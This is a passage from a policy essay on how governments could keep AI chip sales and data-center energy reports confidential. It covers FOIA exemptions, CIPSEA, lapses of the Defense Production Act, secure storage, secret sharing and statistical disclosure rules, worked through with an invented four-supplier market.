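Suppose D, the smallest supplier in the invented market, reports selling 5,000 chips to a company that export investigators know is a front for smugglers. If D filed the report under export control law, investigators could demand D's records and use the report in court. But if D filed it with a statistical agency under CIPSEA, the agency's staff could not tell the investigators about the sale, even if they recognized the customer's name.

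The agency offers this in return for honest answers, even though it looks perverse. D's lawyers would treat an enforcement form as potential evidence and answer each question as narrowly as possible. D would have less reason to be evasive on a statistical form. It is hard to know how much more candid suppliers would be, since the same lawyers would probably review both forms.

Reports under a regulatory promise can reach outsiders in more ways. A prosecutor may need to show one in court, or a committee of Congress may vote to publish it. A company suing D may persuade a judge to order the government to hand over D's report, perhaps on condition that only the lawyers see it. CIPSEA prevents nearly all of these disclosures because it rules out judicial as well as regulatory uses.

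Officials have to decide before they collect data whether to promise that it will be used only for statistics. They can compile statistics from enforcement files, but they can't collect figures under CIPSEA and later use them to enforce a rule. A statistical pledge would defeat the purpose of export control, and of training-compute reports under the EU AI Act, because officials have to be able to act on what a company tells them. Electricity planners and industrial ministries can make that stronger promise.

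Prices are harder to place, because they would help both an industrial ministry and an investigator who wonders why a buyer paid twice the going rate. Collecting them under CIPSEA still seems better, because export officers care much more about who bought a chip than what it cost, and they can demand invoices once they have a suspect.

A government could also send two forms. The Bureau's rules forbid a survey that duplicates adequate data it already has available, but the Federal Register's 2015 explanation allows the Bureau to ask for information that another agency holds and can't share. Suppliers would then report some of the same sales twice. With four suppliers, this adds very little work, and it avoids giving the price data the weaker protection that customer lists need. With 1,400 data centers, it is less clear that the second form would be worth the extra work.

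### When a rival requests the file

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets almost anyone, including a competitor, request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Suppose B requests the report that C filed with the Bureau.

Officials would start with FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, or else specify the kinds of information to withhold or the criteria for withholding it. If Congress passed the statute after October 28, 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The Export Control Reform Act includes that citation. CIPSEA treats release under FOIA as a forbidden use.

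Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act is older than the citation requirement. It gives the Under Secretary some discretion, but it specifies which information to protect and the only ground for releasing it, so a court would probably accept it as an Exemption 3 statute. If Exemption 3 applies, officials can refuse B's request without showing that release would hurt C.

In a case published on Justia, the Commerce Department relied on an older export law to refuse a request for the names of license holders. Its general counsel argued that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

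If no secrecy statute applied, officials would turn to Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person or company. For decades, courts generally let an agency withhold information it had compelled a company to supply only if the agency showed that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

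The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps. A lower court ordered the department to release the figures, and a grocers' trade association appealed. The Supreme Court sided with the grocers, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

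Store-by-store revenue is very similar to what a chip supplier would report, so the decision helps suppliers a great deal. They still have to keep the information private. Nvidia could hardly claim secrecy for the figure of 4 million Hopper chips that Huang announced, but it could claim secrecy for its sales to each customer.

Since 2016, however, FOIA has allowed agencies to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Judges have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. Some look for damage to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* seemed to end. The harm requirement doesn't apply to information covered by Exemption 3, so a secrecy statute protects suppliers better than Exemption 4 alone.

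Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold C's report but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, largely removes that choice. Federal employees who disclose business secrets without legal authority must lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Courts have read the Act as covering at least as much information as Exemption 4, so an official can't choose to release C's exempt report to B unless another law authorizes it. The Act also penalizes leaks of export licensing data, for which section 1761(h) sets no penalty.

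C should hear about the request before the Bureau releases anything. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to notify a company and consider its objections before releasing its confidential commercial information. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their records.

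B could also request an unpublished total instead of C's report. Exemption 4 applies less clearly to the total, because officials calculated it rather than obtaining it from a company. They would have to argue that B could use it to work out what the other suppliers had reported. That argument is strong with four suppliers but weak with 400. It would help if, before B asked, officials had tested the total and recorded why it was unsafe to release.

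European law gives officials more room to weigh the public interest. Under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents, the Commission must refuse access that would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 in US law has no such override. An AI developer that wants to keep its training compute secret might therefore have to argue in the EU, but not in the US, that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the commercial harm.

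### Industry's demand for an explicit exemption

When the Bureau proposed its AI reporting rule in 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested an exemption from FOIA for the reports. CCIA wanted the rule itself to state the exemption. The proposal in the Federal Register relied on section 705(d) and did not mention FOIA.

The explicit sentence would have added little. An agency can't create a FOIA exemption by regulation. Exemption 3 depends on a statute, so it covers the reports only if section 705(d) qualifies, whatever the Bureau announces. The sentence could serve as an assurance of privacy under *Argus Leader*, but the Bureau had already given one by promising confidentiality.

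A clear written promise also has some legal value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after explicitly guaranteeing their confidentiality. The Bureau could easily have added the sentence, if only to reassure companies whose lawyers had not worked through the exemptions, but omitting it was hardly a reason to oppose the rule.

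Companies that want more certainty should ask Congress for a line in the statute that cites Exemption 3 and also covers totals. A Bureau of Indian Affairs list of Exemption 3 statutes includes a pesticide law protecting data that would "directly or indirectly" reveal the identity of individual producers. A similar clause for AI chips could protect any figure that directly or indirectly reveals one supplier's sales or prices. This would help suppliers more than the sentence CCIA wanted, because a competitor is more likely to learn a supplier's sales from a badly designed table than from a successful FOIA request.

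### A promise with an expiry date

A more serious weakness of the Defense Production Act is that most of it is temporary. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It expired on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed until November.

Congress then extended it three times in under a year. The November extension lasted until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the December extension lasted until September 30, according to its 2026 update. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap law that extended defense production programs again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing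 Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as December 11, 2026, so the authority is still in force in early December but is about to expire.

It is unclear what would happen to surveys after another lapse. Section 705 allows the government to collect information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward. But the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 as permanent, so the two-year clause might expire with the rest of the section. Congress presumably meant the clause to have some effect, and a court might well read it that way. Still, a company that didn't want to answer a survey could argue in court that the government's authority to collect the information had expired.

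The secrecy clause is in the same section, so a lapse also raises doubts about whether answers the Bureau already holds would stay confidential. The Trade Secrets Act is permanent and would still cover most of them. Export control precedent also supports continued secrecy. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), a federal appeals court let the department withhold export licensing data even though the older export law had lapsed for several years. Congress had since revived that law, however, and a court might be less willing to allow withholding if Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse permanently.

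A bill in the House, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and raise the maximum fine to $100,000 for either refusing to provide information or breaching its confidentiality. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The longer extension matters more to chip suppliers than the larger fine. Congress renews the Act for ten weeks at a time, which is too short for a government that wants to collect quarterly figures for five years.

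### Two energy surveys

In 2024, a company defeated an Energy Information Administration survey before anyone had tested the survey's promise of secrecy. That January, the agency had obtained emergency approval for the compulsory survey of 82 cryptocurrency miners, whose specialized computers use a lot of electricity. It planned to collect data monthly from February to July.

Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Texas on February 22. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the public comment period that the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires. The judge blocked the survey the next day. He thought they were likely to win and that they faced harms including the disclosure of proprietary information, the cost of answering, and the threat of prosecution for not answering.

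The agency settled on March 1. It agreed to abandon the emergency survey, which it had issued a few months sooner by skipping the public comment period. It also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and to seek public comment on any replacement.

A stronger secrecy law alone would not have saved the survey, because CIPSEA governs how officials handle the answers they collect, and the Paperwork Reduction Act determines whether they may require those answers. The miners' main objection was procedural, and the agency could have avoided it by waiting. Chip suppliers, which have bigger legal budgets than Bitcoin miners, could bring the same kind of lawsuit against an emergency survey of sales or prices.

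The agency has been more patient with data centers, starting with three voluntary pilot studies. It identified 196 companies for them in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The Energy Information Administration's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) lists electricity consumption and site characteristics among the topics. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency said it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey, using the ordinary comment procedure.

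The result is Form EIA-872, an annual survey that the EIA proposed in November 2026. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. Voltgrid News reports that the agency would publish the data only in aggregate under CIPSEA. The agency expects the 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on the survey, or about nine hours each. The Bureau expected its AI reports to take 333 hours per company. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. If answering is voluntary, a few large operators could make the national total much less useful by declining.

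CIPSEA suits this survey because the agency wants to measure electricity demand rather than enforce limits on it. A regulator could not use a data center's answers to fine it for exceeding a power limit, and a competitor could not obtain them through FOIA. But a utility could not use the answers to decide whether to connect a particular site either. It would have to get the figures from the site's owner or from a separate source, such as the planned register of large power users.

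The agency will also have to decide whose secrets it is protecting. Suppose a state has 40 data centers and one cloud company owns 30 of them. Their total electricity use might seem safe to publish because it covers 40 sites, but a competitor that knows who owns them could attribute most of it to that company. The agency should therefore count owners as well as buildings before it publishes figures for a state.

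## Storing the reports and sharing them within government

Secrecy laws penalize officials who leak a supplier's report, but they rarely deter hackers in other countries. Protection against theft depends on how the report reaches the government, how officials store it, and how many people can open it.

### Filing by email

Under the Bureau's 2024 proposal, companies would have emailed their quarterly notices to a single address, then sent detailed answers in whatever form the Bureau later prescribed. In the Federal Register, the Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but proposed no storage rules.

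SIIA objected to the common practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, because anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. It suggested a web portal, possibly modeled on the one where software makers submit security declarations to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CCIA also wanted a safer method than email and asked the Bureau to describe its security protocols in the rule.

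The trade groups were right to worry about email. Even the short notice would have revealed that a company planned to train a very large model within six months. The longer answers had to describe how the company protected its model weights, so a thief who obtained those answers could have used them to plan how to steal the model. The Bureau may have intended to use a safer channel for the longer answers, but it didn't say so.

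Publishing part of the protocols is also reasonable. An agency can announce who may open the reports, how long it keeps them and how soon it will tell companies about a breach, without naming the software it uses. Companies could then hold the agency to those rules.

### Keeping the files

SIIA wanted the Bureau to keep reports in an isolated system, control who could open them and make it hard to copy data out. Suppose C, in the invented market, files its report through a portal that encrypts it on its way to the agency. The agency stores the report encrypted and keeps the keys on a separate machine, so a stolen disk would be unreadable. But encryption doesn't stop someone who logs in with an employee's password, so the agency also has to block bulk downloads and limit what each employee can open.

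Agencies can also store names and figures in separate files. One file would list C's name and contact details under a code number, and the other would list its sales under the same number. Statisticians who calculate totals need only the second file. This works well for 1,400 data centers but is nearly useless for four suppliers, because anyone who sees a figure of 820,000 chips knows it is A's. Storing prices apart from volumes would help more, because a thief would need both files to work out a supplier's revenue.

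Access logs record who opened which file and when. If an official who handles D's license applications opens A's price list, a supervisor can ask why. Logs deter staff only if someone reads them, and they usually expose a theft only after it has happened.

Both trade groups asked the Bureau to keep data to a minimum, which should include deleting it. Prices lose much of their sensitivity once newer chips replace the old ones, so an agency could delete them after a few years. Volumes are harder to delete, because the 50 percent cap on exports to China counts a chip's US shipments since its launch. American agencies also can't destroy records until the National Archives approves a schedule. Deletion has to include backups and any copies that other agencies hold, which is a good reason to let outsiders work with the data where it is instead of sending it to them.

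### Letting researchers in

The Energy Information Administration's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2025) sets out requirements of this kind for outside researchers. Researchers find a dataset in a catalog that the federal statistical agencies share, and apply through a common web portal. They must name their team, list any other data they want to link, describe the results they expect, and show that public data can't answer their question. State and local governments can apply in the same way, but only to develop evidence.

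Before approved researchers get access, their employer must sign an agreement with the EIA, and team members must complete confidentiality training and sign a non-disclosure agreement that also affirms their US citizenship. The team members then become temporary agents of the EIA and work at its headquarters in Washington. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) estimates 20 applicants a year and five hours of security paperwork for each. Nobody had commented on the earlier notice.

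Neither notice mentions checking results before researchers take them out of the building, although statistical agencies commonly review every table a researcher wants to take away. Chip data would need such a review. If a researcher estimated how prices fall with order size and included a separate term for each supplier, those terms would show how much more one supplier charges than another for the same order, even if the published article contained none of the original prices.

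Working on site also can't stop researchers from remembering what they saw, and four suppliers' sales are much easier to remember than the records of 1,400 data centers. For chip data, it would be safer for researchers to write their programs using made-up figures, and for agency staff to run the programs on the real figures and return only the results that pass review.

### What Congress receives

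Many other people are allowed to see supplier-level data. The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Department to share export licensing information, case by case, even with agencies that have no enforcement role. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, can also obtain this information but may disclose confidential details only to Congress.

In December 2025, the senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees used their legal right to these files to request information about planned sales of H200 chips to China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025).

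A law signed that August, U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), makes some of this reporting automatic. The Commerce Department must send the two committees a report every year, with the first due by August 19, 2026. For each license application, the report must give:

- the applicant and the item
- the end-user and its location
- the estimated value
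- the filing date and the decision

The report must also include the results of end-use checks, which verify that buyers are complying with export controls. The department must leave out anything that might jeopardize an ongoing investigation, and everything except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, points out that Congress could already have requested all of this information.

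The law covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on one of two Commerce Department blacklists. A buyer that appears only on the Pentagon's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies would not be in the report. The law also doesn't require the report to include the number of chips, though someone who knows the chip's usual price can estimate the number from the value.

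The House Foreign Affairs Committee went much further on November 19, 2026, when it published confidential license data for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies over six months, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Companies had applied to ship 3.4 million.

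The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published license data before, but in less detail. Its *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) gave the total value for three months of 2022, and a 2021 release included dollar figures for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the committee's chair, Brian Mast, called the 2026 release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the export control act. The act leaves the decision to publish to the full committee, though the committee's statement attributed the release to Mast's own authority.

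Since the total covers two suppliers' chips, Nvidia and AMD can each subtract the approvals for their own chips to find the other's. The commercial damage is probably limited, because approvals aren't shipments and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China. But Huawei now knows roughly how much demand its American competitors were not allowed to meet, and better passwords would not have kept any of this information from the three companies.

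### Sharing with other governments

If the United States gives Malaysia the buyer list it asked for, U.S. officials could include names and quantities but leave out prices, which customs officers don't need. Malaysian law and officials would then largely determine who else saw the list. If it leaked, the United States could refuse to share more but would struggle to punish the person responsible.

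Chemical manufacturers already report under a similar arrangement. The U.S. Code section *Confidentiality of information*, part of the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, exempts their confidential information from FOIA but lets officials share it with the treaty's Technical Secretariat, Congress and enforcement agencies. In legal proceedings, officials must keep the information as confidential as practicable. The government generally has to notify a company before disclosing the company's information in the national interest. The secrecy clause for export licensing has no notice requirement, and chip suppliers would benefit from one.

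Foreign buyers also have reason to worry about what they tell the US government. In early 2026 the Bureau drafted a rule on worldwide AI chip exports, then withdrew it in March after details leaked. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), companies buying more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to disclose the data center's purpose, their business model, the customers renting the computing power, and the architecture of the AI models. Buyers probably could not have obtained the chips without disclosing this information, but they might have lost their customers' trust by doing so.

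The Fudan article is hostile to US policy and relies on leaks, so the draft may have been less intrusive than the article suggests. Still, the worry is reasonable, because another agency within the Commerce Department runs a program to sell complete American AI systems abroad. A foreign cloud company might have to reveal its customers to the same department that helps American competitors win them. The secrecy clause for export licensing wouldn't obviously prevent the two agencies from sharing that information. A firm rule against using license data for export promotion would place little burden on the government.

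### Calculating a total without collecting the figures

Some of these risks would disappear if no government held the individual figures. Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their inputs without seeing one another's. The simplest version, additive secret sharing, splits each number into random pieces that add up to it.

Suppose a ministry, an auditor and a university each run a server, and the four invented suppliers want to calculate their total sales. All the arithmetic wraps around at 10 million, as a seven-digit odometer does, so 10,820,000 becomes 820,000. A picks two random numbers between 0 and 9,999,999 and chooses the third so that the three add up to 820,000 after wrapping. It sends one piece to each server, and the other suppliers do the same:

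| Supplier (invented) | Secret sales | Sent to ministry | Sent to auditor | Sent to university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820,000 | 6,214,907 | 3,870,455 | 734,638 |
| B | 110,000 | 1,532,618 | 9,047,126 | 9,530,256 |
| C | 45,000 | 8,390,271 | 5,602,948 | 6,051,781 |
| D | 25,000 | 4,781,330 | 2,296,513 | 2,947,157 |
| Sum after wrapping | | 919,126 | 817,042 | 9,263,832 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 11,000,000, which wraps to the correct total of 1,000,000. The ministry can't learn anything about A from 6,214,907, because A picked that number at random. Even the ministry and the auditor together couldn't work out A's sales, because their two pieces fit every possible figure equally well. A hacker would have to break into all three servers to find A's figure.

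Boston has used a similar method since 2016 to measure its gender and racial pay gaps. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) explains that the project had stalled because companies feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared payroll data. The organizations that might have held the data for them also feared lawsuits.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes one solution. Each company adds a huge random number to its payroll total and sends the result to the university. It sends the random number to an independent third party, which adds up the random numbers from all the companies and gives the university only their sum. The university adds up the results it received and subtracts the sum of the random numbers to get the combined payroll.

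Participation grew from 69 companies in 2016 to 134 in 2021, when the survey covered 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in wages, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Massachusetts has since chosen the university's platform for the wage reports that a new state law requires from larger employers.

The calculations were easier than getting the project started. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that it took two years to launch, largely because the university had to win the companies' trust and make the system work with ordinary browsers and spreadsheets. The organizers also have to decide what to calculate before each session begins. The two organizations running the system could in theory combine their data to recover a company's figures. The companies rely on those organizations' reputations and the threat of legal liability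 to prevent this. Chip suppliers would probably want at least one server to be outside the government's control.

### False figures and revealing totals

Secret sharing does not stop a supplier from lying. If A entered 920,000 instead of 820,000, the published total would be 1,100,000. A could subtract its false figure and learn that the others had sold 180,000, while everyone else would have the wrong total. The servers could reject impossible entries, such as negative sales, but they could not detect that 920,000 was false. An auditor would have to inspect A's records to find the lie, so at least one outsider would see A's true figure.

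Honest mistakes are also harder to find. If the system produced only a total, nobody could catch a mix-up between servers and chips like customer Y's. In Boston, companies can correct and resubmit their figures during the session, which usually lasts two weeks, but they have to notice the error themselves first.

The total can also reveal a supplier's sales. *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) notes that the method's security guarantees don't apply to the result it discloses. B can still subtract its own sales from the total, just as it could if the ministry had collected the figures on paper.

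Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, calculated how much a group's average salary reveals about one member. The protection comes from participants who are neither the attacker nor the target. With five such people, the attacker's uncertainty about the target's salary falls by less than 5 percent, but limiting the fall to 1 percent takes 24. If there are only two participants, each can work out the other's salary exactly. The designers of the Boston survey recommended at least five contributors.

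When B tries to work out A's sales in the invented market, only C's and D's sales could hide them, and those are too small. Repeating the calculation can reveal more, because if the servers published one total with D and another without it, anyone could subtract to find D's sales.

A more complex protocol could test the total while the figures were still secret and release the total only if it passed. For these four suppliers, the total would probably fail and be withheld.

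## Testing whether a total gives a supplier away

Before publishing a figure, a statistical agency tests whether a reader could use it to work out what one company reported. Statisticians call each figure in a table a cell and withholding one suppression. Agencies mostly choose among three rules. The threshold rule is based on how many companies contributed to the cell, the dominance rule on the largest contributors' share of the total, and the p-percent rule on how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure.

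In the formulas below, T is the cell's total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the contributions from largest to smallest. In the invented market, T is 1,000,000 chips, x₁ is A's 820,000, x₂ is B's 110,000, x₃ is C's 45,000 and x₄ is D's 25,000.

### Counting suppliers and adding up shares

Under the threshold rule, an agency withholds a cell if

number of contributors < m

where m is usually 3. With one contributor, the total is that company's figure, and with two, each can find the other's by subtraction. With three or more, no company can do this alone.

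The invented total has four contributors, so it passes. It would also pass if A had sold 999,997 chips and the others one each, because the rule ignores size. Raising m doesn't fix this. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European handbook on statistical disclosure control, argues that a minimum above three rarely makes sense, because an agency can't know how many contributors' figures a reader already has. In a cell with 100 companies, 99 might be publicly listed and publish the same figures. Anyone could then calculate the last company's figure, but an agency that withheld every cell with 100 or fewer contributors would publish very little.

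The dominance rule deals with size. An agency withholds a cell if its n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × T

A alone has 82 percent of the invented total, which is too much if n = 1 and k = 75. A and B together have 93 percent, which is too much if n = 2 and k = 85.

With n = 1, a total can pass the test and still let one company closely estimate another's figure, even when the agency also applies a threshold of three. In the handbook's example, the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest share is only 50 percent, so the total passes with n = 1 and k = 90. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and estimate the first company's contribution at 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high.

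### Deriving the p-percent rule

The p-percent rule is based on this subtraction. For B, it gives

T − x₂ = 1,000,000 − 110,000 = 890,000

C's and D's sales make this estimate of A too high by T − x₁ − x₂, or 70,000 chips, which is 8.5 percent of A's 820,000. An agency that wants every such estimate to be off by at least p percent withholds the cell if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

At p = 10, the right-hand side is 82,000, so the invented total fails. At p = 5, it is 41,000, and the total passes.

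B could try to improve its estimate by guessing what C and D sold. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide for US agencies, assumes that companies can estimate each other's figures to within 100 percent, that is, between zero and twice the true value. B would then estimate C and D's combined sales at between 0 and 140,000, and A's sales at between 750,000 and 890,000. A's true figure is 820,000, the middle of that range, so each end is off by about 8.5 percent.

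The agency only has to test how well the second-largest company can estimate the largest, because every other company's subtraction gives a worse estimate in percentage terms:

| Who estimates (invented) | Whose sales | Estimate | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A | 1,000,000 | 22% |
| D | A | 975,000 | 19% |
| C | A | 955,000 | 16% |
| B | A | 890,000 | 8.5% |
| A | B | 180,000 | 64% |

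Both the committee and the European handbook prefer the p-percent rule to a dominance rule. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the committee's report, shows why with two cells. In the first, one company contributes 100 and twenty others contribute 1 each. The two largest have 84 percent of the total of 120, so the cell passes a dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85. The second cell adds another company that contributes 100. The two largest have 91 percent of the total of 220, so the cell fails, even though it is slightly safer than the first. In the first cell, a small company can estimate the large one's contribution at 119, which is 19 percent too high. In the second, one large company can estimate the other's at 120, which is 20 percent too high. The p-percent rule gives both cells the same result unless p lies between 19 and 20.

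An agency that switches from n = 2 and k = 85 to the p-percent rule can't match its old decisions exactly. At p = 17.6, every cell that used to pass would still pass, but so would some that used to fail. Raising p to 35.3 would fail all the cells that used to fail, along with some that used to pass. The invented total fails at both settings.

American agencies use different rules. When the committee surveyed them for its 2005 report, the tax authorities used a threshold of three, while the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis used the p-percent rule. The Energy Information Administration, which now plans to survey data centers, used a dominance rule and a stricter version of the p-percent rule. The committee has since replaced the report with an online Data Protection Toolkit, so some of these practices may have changed.

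### If B knows more than its own sales

The basic p-percent rule assumes that B works alone. If C told B its sales, B could subtract both figures:

1,000,000 − 110,000 − 45,000 = 845,000

This is only 3 percent above A's true sales, so the total would now fail at p = 5 as well. If D joined them, they could calculate A's sales exactly. The agency can allow for such coalitions by subtracting the whole coalition's sales from the total, instead of just x₂. With four suppliers, though, a coalition of three includes everyone except A, so no total would pass.

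Rivals who exchanged sales figures would risk an antitrust case, so a formal coalition seems unlikely. The handbook's example of a financial adviser who works for several of the companies is more plausible. A memory maker that supplied B, C and D but not A would be in a similar position. I would not be surprised by such overlaps in the chip industry, where the same few companies make and assemble parts for several designers.

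A single supplier may also be able to guess its rivals' sales much better than to within 100 percent. The stricter relative of the p-percent rule, called the pq rule, allows for this. If companies can estimate each other's figures to within q percent before anything is published, the agency withholds the cell if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/q) × x₁

The best single guess within one of Epoch AI's factor-of-two ranges for chip sales is off by at most a third, so q is about 33. With p = 10, the total would pass only if C and D together sold at least 30 percent as much as A, or 246,000 chips, but they sell 70,000. An agency that used the basic rule at p = 10 would in effect ignore B's access to estimates of C's sales.

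### Subsidiaries and waivers

Suppose A sells its chips through two subsidiaries that each report sales of 410,000. If the agency treats them as separate companies, the two largest contributors have 82 percent of the total, and the cell passes with n = 2 and k = 85. It also easily passes the p-percent rule, because all other sales come to 180,000, or 44 percent of 410,000. But B can subtract its own 110,000 from the total and estimate A's combined sales to within 8.5 percent. The handbook therefore tells agencies to add up all of a company's branches before applying a rule.

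Reports from separately owned companies may also need to be combined if they cover the same chips. Google and Broadcom, for example, both know how many of Google's chips Broadcom delivers. If Nvidia, Google and Broadcom all filed reports, a total covering only Nvidia's and Google's chips would seem to pass a threshold of three, but Nvidia could subtract its own chips and find Google's exact number.

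A company can also waive its protection. The agency then checks how closely the largest of the other contributors could estimate the sales of the largest company that has not signed a waiver. If A signed one, the agency would check how closely A could estimate B's sales. The remaining 70,000 chips are 64 percent of B's sales, so the total would pass at p = 10. Waivers from B, C and D would not help, because A would still need protection from B.

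Protection is usually automatic, but the handbook explains that European trade statisticians apply special protection only to companies that have asked for it. They withhold a cell if such a company is its largest contributor and accounts for more than a set share of the total. The standard rules would have removed a very large part of the detailed trade tables, and companies had not seriously complained about the lighter approach. The lighter approach would probably fail for AI chips, because most chip suppliers are so secretive about their customers and prices that they would ask for protection immediately.

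### Keeping the settings secret

Agencies can tell companies which rule they use, but the committee and the handbook both advise them to keep the values of p, n and k secret. Suppose the agency announces that p = 5 and publishes the invented total, which passes. B now knows that C and D together sold at least 5 percent as much as A. A's sales can therefore be at most

890,000 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 847,600

That is only 3.4 percent above the true figure, so announcing p has left A with less protection than the 5 percent the agency intended.

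Readers can work out withheld values in the same way. In the committee's example, they can use the other figures in the table to narrow a withheld cell to between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency's protection leaves a range of exactly 20 percent on each side of the true value, they can conclude that the value is 100.

The drawback of keeping p secret is that suppliers can't check whether the agency chose a sensible value. A ministry could let an independent auditor see p and confirm that it applied the rule correctly. This seems better than publishing p, at least while one supplier is so far ahead of the rest.

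### Livestock prices: from 3/60 to 3/70/20

In 2001, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had to choose a confidentiality rule for meatpacking, a concentrated industry, and it withheld far too much under the first rule it chose. A 1999 law required USDA to collect prices from meatpackers and publish them without revealing individual companies' transactions. From April 2, 2001, packers reported two or three times a day, and USDA aimed to publish each report within an hour.

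USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001) describes the first rule, known as 3/60. The department could publish a figure only if at least three companies reported and none accounted for 60 percent or more of the volume. It applied this test separately to every cell in every report. Between April 2 and June 14, it withheld 703 of 2,376 scheduled daily cattle and swine reports, or about 30 percent. Many of the others were missing lines or sections. At a U.S. House hearing, an Agriculture Committee member complained that the gaps undermined the purpose of the law.

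The department replaced the rule on August 20, 2001, with one called 3/70/20. It has three conditions, all of which apply to the most recent 60 days:

- at least three companies must each provide data at least half of the time
- no company may provide more than 70 percent of the data
- no company may be the only one reporting more than 20 percent of the time

The department calculated that the new rule would have withheld fewer than 2 percent of the same reports, a far smaller share than the old rule withheld. The calculation covers only the first ten weeks and doesn't count what the new rule withheld later.

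The higher percentage limit was probably not the main reason. Suppose three packers of equal size report on ten mornings. All three buy cattle on one morning, and only two buy on each of the other nine, rotating so that each packer misses three. Under 3/60, those nine reports fail because they have only two contributors. Under 3/70/20, all ten pass, because over the whole period each packer reports 70 percent of the time, has about a third of the volume and never reports alone.

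On a morning with two buyers, either packer could still work out the other's purchases if it knew who else had bought. In defense of the new rule, the department argued that packers wouldn't know this, because which companies submitted data varied at random for most reports and the department kept both their number and their names secret.

AI chip suppliers don't have that protection. They are widely known, and the large ones sell chips every quarter. A would have about 82 percent of the invented market whether the agency looked at one month or the last twelve, so the total would fail 3/70/20 just as it failed 3/60. Averaging over time helps only when the largest contributor keeps changing.

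The 70 percent limit also has the gap described earlier for dominance rules with n = 1. Three chip suppliers with 50, 49 and 1 percent of sales would satisfy 3/70/20, yet the second could estimate the first's sales to within 2 percent. USDA's *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline* acknowledges considerable concentration among packers, and describes regional groupings and rolling averages that let the department show more data. For chips, an agency would be safer copying USDA's willingness to revise a rule after ten weeks of evidence than copying 3/70/20.

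### Industrial gas suppliers

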